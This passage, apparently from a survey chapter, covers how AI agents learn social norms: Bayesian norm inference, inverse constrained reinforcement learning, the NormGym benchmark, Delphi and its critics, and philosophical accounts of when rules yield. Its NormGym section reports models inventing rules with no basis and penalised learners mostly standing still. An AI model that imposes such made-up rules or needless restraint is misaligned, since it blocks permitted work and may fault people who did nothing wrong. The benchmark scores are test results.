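Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found two main causes, one of which they call accidentally fulfilled prohibitions. Because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, the dirt never rose above 55%, and learners often concluded that nobody is allowed to move when it does. An agent that believed in this ban would have an extra reason to keep the river clean, which is presumably why the learners took ordinary cleaning as evidence for it.

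The definition of a norm makes such errors likely. The learner's belief in a norm is its probability that all agents comply with the rule nearly all the time. This is an empirical expectation, but on Bicchieri's account a social norm also requires a normative expectation. Because the definition omits the second, the learner can also pick up regularities that nobody cares about.

The other cause is that candidate rules overlap. The list includes separate duties to clean the river at 30% dirt, 35%, 40% and so on up to 60%. A cleaner who always acts at 30% also complies with the others, so a learner that updates each rule separately credits several rules for the same behaviour.

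Exact inference would avoid this by "explaining away", where once one rule accounts for the evidence, the evidence stops supporting its rivals. Suppose the candidates are "no blending before six" and "no blending before seven", each with a starting belief of 0.05, and that a quiet 5am is twice as likely if either or both are in force. After nine quiet mornings, separate updating gives each rule 0.96. Exact updating, which compares combinations of rules, gives each about 0.50, with only a 2.5% chance that both are in force, because one is enough to explain the silence. Suppose the tenants also wait on nine occasions at half past six, which only the seven o'clock rule makes more likely. Exact updating then raises that rule to nearly 1 and returns the six o'clock rule to about 0.05, where it started, while separate updating leaves it at 0.96.

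A rule to keep quiet until six is redundant if another rule requires quiet until seven, but it does no harm, so the precision figures make the learner look worse than it would be in practice. The ban on moving at all when the river is more than 55% dirty would do harm, because an agent that obeyed it would stand still just when the river most needed cleaning.

### Passing norms on and making them up

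To study how norms persist, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans. The community had six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer took over its role and started with a belief of 0.05 in every rule.

Prohibitions passed easily between generations. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because a newcomer could watch five others obeying it. Obligations did not persist even when agents lived for 600 steps, because each applied to a single role, so a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch.

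This failure comes partly from the agents' design. Every ten steps, they redrew the set of norms they followed. If an agent dropped an obligation halfway through a task, it abandoned the task, which left newcomers with even less to observe. The result therefore doesn't show that obligations are inherently harder to pass on than bans, although the shortage of role models would also affect a human apprentice who could only watch.

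In the last experiment, three learners with no established norms watched one another. Each followed rules that it thought might be in force, and the others treated this behaviour as evidence. Their beliefs converged without any sanctions, but many of the resulting norms were useless. In nearly half of the runs, the learners apparently came to believe that one must not move while facing east. A useful norm, that egalitarians must clean the river, emerged more often, in about 60% of runs, but so did the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. Since learners also inferred that ban by mistake in the first experiment, some of these emergent norms may be shared misreadings of the environment.

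Agents learn quickly because each one treats the others as if they knew the norms for certain, and this assumption also helps explain the result. It is nearly true of experienced agents, but beginners mistake each other's guesses for knowledge. For example, tenants who all moved in on the same day could end up with a rule about keeping quiet if each waited to see what the others would do.

### Inferring constraints from an expert

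Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a related method that engineers developed mainly for robots. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define it as using demonstrations of expert agents' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they respect. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward the expert is pursuing. The constrained version, according to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), takes that reward as known and infers what the expert is avoiding.

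The version by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives each possible course of action ξ the probability

*P*(ξ) = *e*^*R*(ξ) / *Z*

where *R*(ξ) is its total reward and *Z* is a number that makes the probabilities of all the feasible courses of action add up to 1. A constraint removes some of them, which makes the rest more probable. The method looks for the constraint that removes as much probability as possible without removing anything that the expert did. If Ben can blend at 5am or wait, with the same payoffs as before, he waits with probability 0.27. Forbidding early blending raises this to 1, so each quiet morning makes the constraint 3.7 times as likely relative to no constraint.

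The evidence builds up faster than in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's method because the constraint is absolute. But this also means that if Ben blends early even once, the method rejects the constraint entirely. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their demonstrations must contain no violations. That requirement is reasonable for a robot learning from a careful expert, but few buildings have tenants who all keep every rule.

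This method can also learn too many prohibitions. If it may forbid any combination of acts, the best explanation of the data is always that everything the expert didn't do is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time and stopping when the next one would improve the fit too little. A new constraint improves the fit only by ruling out behaviour that the earlier ones allow. Once the method has adopted the seven o'clock rule, adding the six o'clock rule wouldn't improve the fit, so the method does a kind of explaining away that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can't.

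The method still misses some real prohibitions and infers others that don't exist. In a simulated grid, it failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, since almost nobody heading for the goal would have moved that way anyway. When it analysed 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, it correctly located the obstacle but also marked as forbidden three places that people were free to enter.

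In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replaced the list of possible constraints with a neural network that classifies each act as allowed or forbidden. To illustrate the aim, they describe an expert who takes a longer route over a second bridge because there is a lion on the first. A robot that knows only that shorter routes earn more reward can infer from the expert's detour that it should avoid the first bridge.

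They also tested whether constraints learned from one simulated robot would work for others with different bodies or goals. With their method, the new robots performed as well as experts. With two simpler methods, the robots never broke the constraints but earned less reward than robots that ignored them, apparently because the constraints those methods learned were too restrictive. How often a learner breaks the rules is therefore a poor measure of how well it has learned them.

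The robot in the lion example never learns whether the expert avoids the bridge because of a lion, a toll or a local taboo. Scobee and Sastry treat a speed limit and the limits of a car's engine as the same kind of constraint. A designer who only wants a robot to stay out of trouble may not care about the difference, but norms differ from physical constraints because people can waive them, resent violations and accept apologies. These methods also learn only what an agent must not do, so they have no direct way to represent a duty such as paying the cleaner.

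Later work relaxes some of the restrictions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a probability distribution over candidate constraints instead of a single best guess. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) learns soft constraints, which an agent may sometimes break, though it incurs a penalty. Soft constraints seem closer to how most people treat the blender rule.

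### Asking people

Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle proposed in 2017 that a robot could also learn norms from people's reports about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden in a particular context. Their approach combines deontic logic with Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents a belief as an interval instead of a single probability.

Suppose Ana asks 20 tenants whether early blending is forbidden. Twelve say yes, three say no and five don't know. A simple Dempster–Shafer treatment gives "forbidden" the interval from 0.60 to 0.85. The lower figure is the share of tenants who say yes, and the upper figure is the share who don't say no. If Ana has asked nobody, the interval runs from 0 to 1. If ten tenants say yes and ten say no, both ends of the interval are 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 could describe both cases, although in the first Ana should ask around and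 in the second she has learned that the building is divided.

Reports can cover situations that the learner has never seen. A tenant can explain that the quiet rule has an exception for a sick child, even if no child has been sick since Ana arrived. A learner that only watches would treat the parent's blending as evidence against the rule, unless its list already contained a version with that exception. But people may describe a stricter standard than they follow, or misjudge what others think, as Dawes's landlords did. A learner should therefore compare what people report with what they do.

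### What a knock on the wall adds

Sanctions are a third source of evidence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left them out of their experiments, but they point out that a sanction shows that a norm exists and gives people a motive to comply. Sanctions can also be strong evidence. Suppose that when someone runs a blender early in the morning, neighbours knock 60% of the time if the building has a quiet norm and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Each knock multiplies the odds of a norm by 12, so three knocks raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.99, whereas it took nine quiet mornings to pass 0.95 in the earlier example.

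Ana can't tell from the knock alone what the offence was, though, because she might have been playing music while the blender ran. She also has to notice when others use a blender and nobody knocks, because that is evidence against the norm.

### Newcomers among arbitrary norms

*NormGym*, the test that Li and colleagues built around 50 silly rules, measures how well current language models handle this kind of evidence. A newcomer enters a grid world laid out as a café, with between five and nine other agents. It has to reach a place such as the counter or a seat and then leave. Any agent that breaks the hidden norm gets a red X for one step, which everyone can see. The norms belong to four families:

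- Access: for example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure: agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination: the queue at the counter must follow a particular shape, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation: the colour of an agent's shirt determines which door it must use.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, and at each step it writes down its current guess. It then uses its final statement in six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. Li and colleagues designed all six so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes both parts of its task without breaking the norm. The table gives the percentage of joint successes in the café.

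| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the prompt stated the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than following it. Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol came almost entirely from the queue norms. Opus 5 did nearly as well in unfamiliar layouts, at 51.3%, so what it learned wasn't specific to the café. Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%.

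The human figure of 88% is based on the best performance on each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, or about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues reported the best to check that people can solve the tasks. The average person may have done much worse, so the figure can't be used to judge whether Opus 5 is better or worse than a typical newcomer.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' stated beliefs improved in accuracy most after a model's own violations, less after it saw others break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another group. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after being penalised itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief long before, because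 even if each of those moves were only 10% less likely under the inferred rule, together they would cut the rule's odds by a factor of about 80 million.

The design of the test may account for some of this. A model's prompt covers only the last ten steps, plus up to five older steps that involved a sanction, apparently the model's own. The prompt also reports the model's own sanctions in text, whereas the model has to spot other agents' red marks in an image. The models therefore never saw all 173 moves at once, and their own mistakes were more prominent and stayed in the prompt longer than other agents' mistakes. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. Researchers could test how much of the difference lies in the models by giving them a running record of what everyone did and who was sanctioned.

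The language models also accepted too many rules, like the learner in the orchard. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules when there was only one norm. Of all the rules it stated, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated the instructions. In one case it correctly described a bent queue, then added rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. Joint success doesn't penalise such additions unless they stop the newcomer from finishing. They would matter more if the newcomer also had to enforce the norm, because it might criticise people who had done nothing wrong.

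Li and colleagues trained conventional reinforcement learners from scratch for a million steps on each norm, but the learners picked up very little from penalties alone. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of two designs completed every task in the café but had a joint success rate of only 6.7%. Adding penalties raised that rate to 8.0% and lowered the task score to 10.7%. The penalised learner spent more than half of its steps waiting, probably because standing still was the safest way to avoid a penalty.

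Finally, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training had the model both choose permissible actions and judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. It raised joint success in the café from 0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes) and brought the model's accuracy at judging moves to 83.6%, where guessing would score 50%. In those exercises, however, the model received a history of behaviour and sanctions that had already been collected. When it had to gather the evidence itself while pursuing a task, it still made almost no use of what happened to other agents.

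## Models trained to judge everyday conduct

NormGym's newcomers had to work out invented norms from what happened around them. A model can learn familiar norms more quickly, because people have already written down many judgements that it can learn from. The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in October 2021. A user typed in an act, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "It's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries to the public demo. Delphi's underlying language model is now several generations old, and Delphi is now interesting mainly for how its makers built it and for the argument it provoked.

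### Turning labels into verdicts

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which pools 1.7 million examples from four earlier datasets. This collection is different from Ziems and colleagues' NormBank.

| Dataset | What people judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | everyday situations and actions | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | actions in short stories | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | social media posts that may be offensive | 28,000 |
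| ETHICS | clear-cut moral scenarios | 21,000 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the 1.7 million training examples come from Social Chemistry, which has only 365,000 labelled breakdowns. Each breakdown must therefore have supplied about four examples on average. Jiang and colleagues used templates to rewrite the labelled items as questions and answers, so the examples are not all separate human judgements.

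The examples come in two formats. In the free-form format, the input is an act and the output is a short judgement, so "running a blender at 5am" might produce "It's rude". In the yes/no format, the input is a claim, such as "we should not pay women and men equally", and the output accepts or rejects it ("No, we should"). The first release also had a relative format, which compared two acts and drew on a fifth dataset called Scruples, but the team later removed this format from the demo.

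Jiang and colleagues started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that already had extra training on common-sense questions, and fine-tuned it on the Norm Bank. Common sense matters here because many verdicts depend on how the world works. For example, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong because the child could be electrocuted.

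The next table shows how often each model's verdict matched the workers' label on examples left out of Delphi's training data. The figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller training set come from the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| Delphi, trained on 0.1% of the examples | 86.9% |
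| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not give language models enough moral sense and that they need explicit "moral textbooks". The scores are weak evidence for this, because Delphi was trained on over a million examples in the style of the test, while GPT-4 had none in its prompt. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt closed about two-thirds of its gap with Delphi, and Delphi needed fewer than 2,000 training examples to reach 86.9%. Most of Delphi's knowledge probably came from general text, as with the models that Forbes and colleagues trained, and the examples mainly showed which kind of answer would count as correct.

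### Mowing the lawn at night

Among the verdicts that Jiang and colleagues published, several are close to the blender rule.

| Mowing the lawn … (paraphrased) | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| in the daytime | It's expected |
| late at night | It's rude |
| late at night, at a remote house | It's okay |
| late at night, out of the neighbours' hearing | It is ok |
| with a mower stolen from a neighbour | It's rude |

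This is impressive for its time, because the model learned the exception for remote houses in training, whereas a programmer using default logic would have had to write it by hand. The last verdict is less impressive, since most people would call stealing a mower worse than rude.

Other verdicts were inconsistent. The magazine Nautilus reported that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Delphi labeled mixing bleach with ammonia dangerous, but okay "for an experiment", although the fumes are just as toxic in an experiment. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that Delphi has pervasive social biases and limited awareness of other cultures. Users could not tell good verdicts from bad ones from the output alone, because all of them were worded briefly and confidently, without reasons.

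### The objection that every verdict is a prescription

A detailed criticism appeared the same year in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021). The peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), extends the criticism to all models of this type.

The training data are pairs of a situation *s* and a judgement *j*, and training presumably minimizes the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all the pairs. If this works perfectly, the model's probabilities will match the results of a poll of the people who supplied the data, taken at the time they supplied it. Nothing in the procedure could take the model beyond those people's opinions.

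Talat and colleagues also doubt that all the data concern morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is medical advice. Its answer to "Drinking coffee if you're Mormon" was "you shouldn't", which reports a religious rule. Even the question "Should I do my homework?" may concern what someone wants, what would serve their goals or what the rules require. A line of text can also leave the situation unclear. One published comparison rated stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger", but the first phrase could mean either that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim had one.

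Talat and colleagues' central claim is that a model that generates moral judgements "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that "It's rude" states how people ought to behave, whatever the programmers intended. A descriptive project would report conflicting judgements in the data as findings, but a system that has to give one verdict must somehow remove the conflict.

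Talat and colleagues argue that pooling the labels is a bad way to settle moral questions. Pooling can work when a question has an answer that anyone can check. In 1907, for example, Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that the majority view can be unjust, as with hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. They add that societies revise their norms through debate, and nobody can debate with a model or hold it responsible for what it outputs.

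### What the reply concedes

Jiang and colleagues reply that they publish the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, without endorsing them. They argue that learning from many people's examples leaves less room for the researchers' own values than choosing a set of principles would. They also point out that software already screens job applicants and drives cars, so refusing to teach models about norms doesn't stop software from making moral decisions.

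The 2025 version also describes Delphi more modestly. The team now says that Delphi predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and that most of the workers were educated and white. The first version dismissed applying ethical theories to real situations as "arbitrary and simplistic". The journal article instead cites the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that principles of justice should both fit and correct people's considered judgements, and it includes two experiments that add top-down constraints. It still calls the Norm Bank a textbook, although nobody is endorsing the opinions it records.

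The objection about whom the labels represent has succeeded, since the new description largely incorporates it. The objection about prescription is right about Delphi's output but does not hold for every possible model. A program that printed "about 60% of these workers would call this rude" would be reporting a poll. The team's own practice also mixed description with prescription. Talat and colleagues note that three of Delphi's makers marked outputs they considered approximately correct, including the advice not to drink coffee while pregnant. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists allows moderate amounts. The makers should have surveyed people if "correct" meant that an output matched what people think.

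The point about responsibility seems weaker, because a company that installs a faulty lift is accountable even though the lift has no agency. Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that need no moral reasoning, such as seat belts. Such measures suit some hazards, but a chatbot can't sensibly answer a question about a noisy neighbour without using norms. Jiang and colleagues have the better argument here, although it supports giving models information about norms, not necessarily building a machine that issues verdicts.

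### Sixty–forty and ninety-nine to one

A system that prints the most common answer will print "It's rude" whether 60 or 99 out of 100 people think an act is rude. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied the level of agreement, which such an answer omits. They collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, about 400 per dilemma on average. The minority share of verdicts ranged from almost nothing to nearly half. They deliberately included many divisive dilemmas, so the sample doesn't show how often forum members disagree.

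Chen and colleagues then asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each and rate their confidence. Some saw how the forum's verdicts were split, some saw how certain each side had sounded, some saw both and the rest saw neither. Everyone then judged the same dilemmas again. A judgement "weakened" if the person changed the verdict or became less confident, and "strengthened" if they kept the verdict and became more confident.

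| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened, where confidence could still rise |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| certainty of each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| division of verdicts | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Participants saw no arguments, so the numbers alone changed their judgements. Many of the changes were only shifts in confidence, and the study doesn't measure the influence of an AI verdict. Still, it supports the claim that publishing moral judgements affects moral opinion. It also weakens that claim as a criticism of Delphi in particular, because an honest opinion poll would have an effect too. Replacing "It's rude" with a percentage would make Delphi's output more accurate but not neutral.

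People in the minority weakened their position less often when their side was at least as certain as the majority. A single label would have hidden both the minority and its confidence. Even Chen and colleagues' tallies lose some information, because they merge "the poster is at fault" with "everyone is at fault".

Labels also depend on who gives them. *Beyond Right and Wrong* took 450 situations from Social Chemistry, all of which came with a negative rule of thumb. A new group of 871 American raters judged 78% of the rewritten situations socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. The new raters therefore accepted about a fifth of the acts that one worker had condemned, even though the original workers were also American.

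Differences between cultures are harder to see because Delphi's verdicts, like the rules of thumb behind them, are worded as if they applied to everyone. Its verdicts could reflect Mormon rules about coffee when the user mentioned Mormons, but when the user named no group, they defaulted to the views of the mostly white American workforce.

### Who would say something?

A verdict also leaves out whether people expect anyone to act on it. Ana may think running the blender early is harmless but expect her neighbours to condemn it, and still not expect any of them to knock on her door. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, raters predicted what the violator would feel in each situation, and said what relatives and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should do.

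Raters expected 22% of close contacts to do nothing, compared with 38% of acquaintances and 60% of strangers. They expected direct confrontation, verbal or physical, from 35% of close contacts but only 8% of strangers. They also thought people would gossip but shouldn't. The act is the same in every case, so a single rating of how wrong it is can't represent this pattern.

The study gave the same questions to six language models. On plain ratings of wrongness and inappropriateness, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the human averages, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated the acts less severely and three smaller open models rated them more severely. This fits the 2025 finding that AI models can predict typical ratings of everyday conduct better than individual people can.

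The models did worse on reactions. They predicted too much gossip and verbal confrontation, and the open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, whereas people continued to favour restraint. The commercial models did, however, shift towards inaction for strangers. Models also underestimated how often close contacts would feel some shame or guilt themselves, putting it at 4% to 11% of the time, compared with raters' estimate of about 19%.

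The models predicted what observers would do less accurately as the observer became more distant, but the size of the drop is unclear. One passage gives average F1 scores of 0.8 for close contacts and 0.7 for acquaintances, while another gives 0.69 and 0.56. The study attributes the errors to the models lacking the concept of a conditional preference, but its data can't establish that, because the same errors could come from training text in which angry reactions are more common than silence. The human answers are themselves predictions, and people may overestimate how often others intervene. If they do, the models' predictions are even further from what neighbours actually do.

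### Violations in stories and comic strips

Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested a simpler skill, recognising what has happened in a scene. They chose five familiar norms, including knocking before entering a room and not littering, and wrote six versions of a story about each with GPT-4o's help. In some versions a character follows the norm, with or without praise. In others the character breaks it, and bystanders ignore the breach, give gentle advice or scold. In the last version, someone also scolds the bystanders who failed to object, an example of Axelrod's metanorm. GPT-4o then turned each of the 30 stories into a four-panel comic strip.

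Five models answered eight questions about each story: what the norm was, whom it applied to, and six yes-or-no questions about compliance, praise and punishment.

| Model | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The high scores should be compared with a baseline of 69%, which a program would get by answering "no" to all six yes-or-no questions, because each event occurs in only some of the versions. Metanorm stories were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75%. Two of the authors decided the correct answers, but outside readers who checked the answers for two of the norms agreed with at least 95% of them. Those readers also had little trouble with the comics, so bad drawing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between text and images.

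These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. That would not show much about their judgement, because a question like "Does a punisher punish those who do not punish norm violators?" is about events in a story. A model could answer it perfectly and still greatly overestimate how many strangers would complain about a blender.

### Right action, wrong reason

Suppose two assistants both tell Ana to wait until seven to use the blender. One explains that Ben is asleep next door, and the other that blenders are dangerous before dawn. Any test that checks only the verdict would give them the same mark, even though only the first has identified why the norm applies.

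*NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that marks a model's explanation as well as the action it proposes. It has 1,420 short video clips filmed from the wearer's point of view. People annotated 190 of them, and a language model annotated the rest. The model under test sees frames from about five seconds of video and has to propose what the wearer should do next, without a list of options. In the most structured version of the task, it must list visible facts, the reasons those facts support and the actions those reasons support. For a wearer about to make noise, one chain might run from "it is dark and the neighbour's curtains are closed" to "noise would wake him" to "wait".

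Three scores, each from 0 to 1, compare the answer with the annotation. *Q*_A measures how well the proposed actions match, *Q*_F does the same for the facts, and *Q*_S measures whether the right facts and reasons are attached to the right actions. The overall score for a clip is their geometric mean:

*R* = (*Q*_A × *Q*_F × *Q*_S)^(1/3)

A score near zero on any part brings the whole result close to zero. The table shows average results for five of the 12 models with the structured prompt.

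| Model | Actions | Facts | Support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.368 | 0.423 | 0.379 | 0.385 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.348 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.381 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.327 | 0.433 | 0.342 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.283 | 0.403 | 0.368 | 0.340 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.265 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.314 |

Models were better at describing the scene than at listing reasonable actions in it. In one clip, the person wearing the camera has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby player. A smaller Qwen model proposed serving it over the net. This action fits the game, but the model's justification consisted of general remarks about keeping a rally going and did not account for the player waiting for the shuttlecock.

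The annotations can't list every sensible action, and a sensible answer that isn't listed loses marks, so GPT-5.2's overall score of 0.385 doesn't mean that it behaves reasonably 38.5% of the time. Three people who tried 30 of the clips averaged only 0.257 for matching the annotated actions, lower than every model's score for its chosen action on the full human-annotated set. Li and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that the models are more competent, because the people and the models worked under different conditions. Two annotators who worked on the same clips had an agreement of 0.91 for reasons but only 0.61 for the final choice of action. People can accept the same considerations and still choose differently, which is another reason not to treat one label as the only correct answer.

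The overall score is also a weak test of reasons. Li and colleagues replaced the reasons in the human annotations with wrong ones, leaving the facts and actions unchanged, and the altered answers still scored 0.830, more than twice the best model's result. Replacing the reasons with generic ones gave 0.804 overall but lowered the support score to 0.524, so anyone who wants to know whether a model has the right reasons should look at the support score separately.

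Even a high support score would apply only to the reasons a model writes down. The model might choose an action by imitating similar scenes and then compose an explanation that fits. To check whether Ben's sleep affects the advice, a researcher could change the scene so that Ben is away for the week and see whether the assistant still tells Ana to wait.

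## When a rule of thumb should give way

If Ben is away and nobody else can hear, Ana can run her blender at 5am without disturbing anyone. Whether the quiet rule still gives her a reason to wait depends on what kind of rule it is.

In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished summary rules (the term Kaplan borrows) from rules that define a practice. A summary rule grows out of past decisions, so anyone may reconsider it when a case looks unusual. A practice rule comes before the cases it covers. Without the rules of baseball, someone could hit a ball with a stick and run, but she couldn't steal a base or strike out. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best for everyone would seem not to understand the game.

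Rawls thought that promising is a practice too. It accepts some excuses, but not the general excuse that breaking the promise would do more good, because the point of promising is to give up the freedom to decide later on that basis, so that others can plan around the promise. He was defending a form of utilitarianism, the view that morality is about producing the best consequences. In his version, consequences justify the practice, and its rules settle what each person should do. Insofar as the quiet rule only summarises facts about sleep, it has no force while Ben is away. If Ana had promised her landlord not to blend before seven, she would need an excuse that the practice accepts, such as an emergency or the landlord's permission.

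J.J.C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) gives rules much less authority. If keeping a rule gives the best results in 99% of cases, someone who is short of time or likely to favour herself should follow it. But if she has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust her own impartiality, and knows that breaking the rule will do more good this time, Smart called keeping it rule worship, since its only authority came from its results. He applied this to promises as well, using the example of a man who promises a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the man sees that a hospital would do more good with the money, and nobody else knows about the promise. Smart thought the hospital should get it.

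This argument is persuasive for summary rules. It is weaker for promises, because the example works only if the promise is secret. In ordinary life, people would stop relying on the word of someone who recalculated whether to keep each promise.

R.M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes between "intuitive" and "critical" thinking. In everyday intuitive thinking, people apply fairly simple principles that they have learned well enough to feel bad about breaking. They use critical thinking, which considers the consequences in full, to choose which principles to teach and to decide what to do when principles conflict. An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias would need only critical thinking. Ordinary people have little time and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is justified, so Hare thought they should usually stick to their principles. He could agree with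 Smart about which act is best and still want people to feel reluctant before breaking a rule. Bernard Williams objected that people can't sincerely hold a conviction while also regarding it as a useful device. This objection is serious for convictions about loyalty or honesty, but less so for a rule about something like a blender.

### When thinking is worth the cost

A small model makes the case for rules more exact. Suppose that following a rule gives the right answer in 90% of cases and deliberating gives it in 97%. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong decision and *c* the extra cost of deliberating, in time, effort or delay. The expected cost of following the rule is 0.10*L*, and the expected cost of deliberating is 0.03*L* + *c*. Deliberation therefore pays only when

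0.07*L* > *c*

If deliberating causes a loss of 1, it is worthwhile only when a mistake would cause a loss of more than 14.3. Waking Ben would cause him a loss of 5, so Ana should follow the rule about smoothies without deliberating.

The model assumes that Ana knows the stakes and both success rates before she starts deliberating. It also treats her case as average, although people often notice at once when a case is unusual. In the next table, the success rates change and the cost of deliberating stays at 1.

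| Situation | Rule is right | Deliberation is right | Deliberate if the loss is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary case | 90% | 97% | 14.3 |
| visibly unusual case | 50% | 97% | 2.1 |
| ordinary case, biased thinker | 90% | 85% | never |

The last row shows the case that worried Hare. If bias makes Ana's deliberation less reliable than the rule, she should follow the rule even when deliberating takes no time or effort.

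Another assumption is that wrongly breaking the rule is as bad as wrongly keeping it. Suppose Ana should break the rule in 10 of every 100 cases, and her deliberation is right 97% of the time, both when she should break it and when she shouldn't. On average, she will rightly decide to break it in 9.7 of those 10 cases and wrongly decide to break it in 2.7 of the other 90, so only 78% of her decisions to break it will be right. If wrongly breaking the rule is more than 3.6 times as bad as wrongly keeping it, she should keep it even when she concludes that she should break it. This doesn't refute Smart, whose example assumes that the person knows she is right, but people seldom know that.

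The model also omits how deliberation affects other people. If Ben can sleep soundly only because he knows that Ana never reconsiders the rule, then knowing that she might would disturb his sleep even on mornings when she decides to be quiet.

### Duties that can outweigh one another

W.D. Ross thought that consequences were only part of what matters. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several prima facie duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others and not harming them. A prima facie duty is what one ought to do unless another duty outweighs it. If someone breaks a promise to meet a friend because she has stopped to help accident victims, she does the right thing, but the promise still counts and she should make it up to her friend. Ross thought some duties were generally weightier than others, especially the duty not to harm,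 but he gave no formula for comparing them, so people have to use their judgement in each case.

In the mid-2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built MedEthEx, a program that learns from examples when one duty should give way to another. It deals with patients who refuse treatment, where a health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. For each option, the user enters a whole number from −2 to 2 for how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The program then subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty. It starts with a rule that ranks any option above any other, then adds conditions on these differences until the rule matches ethicists' judgements in the training cases.

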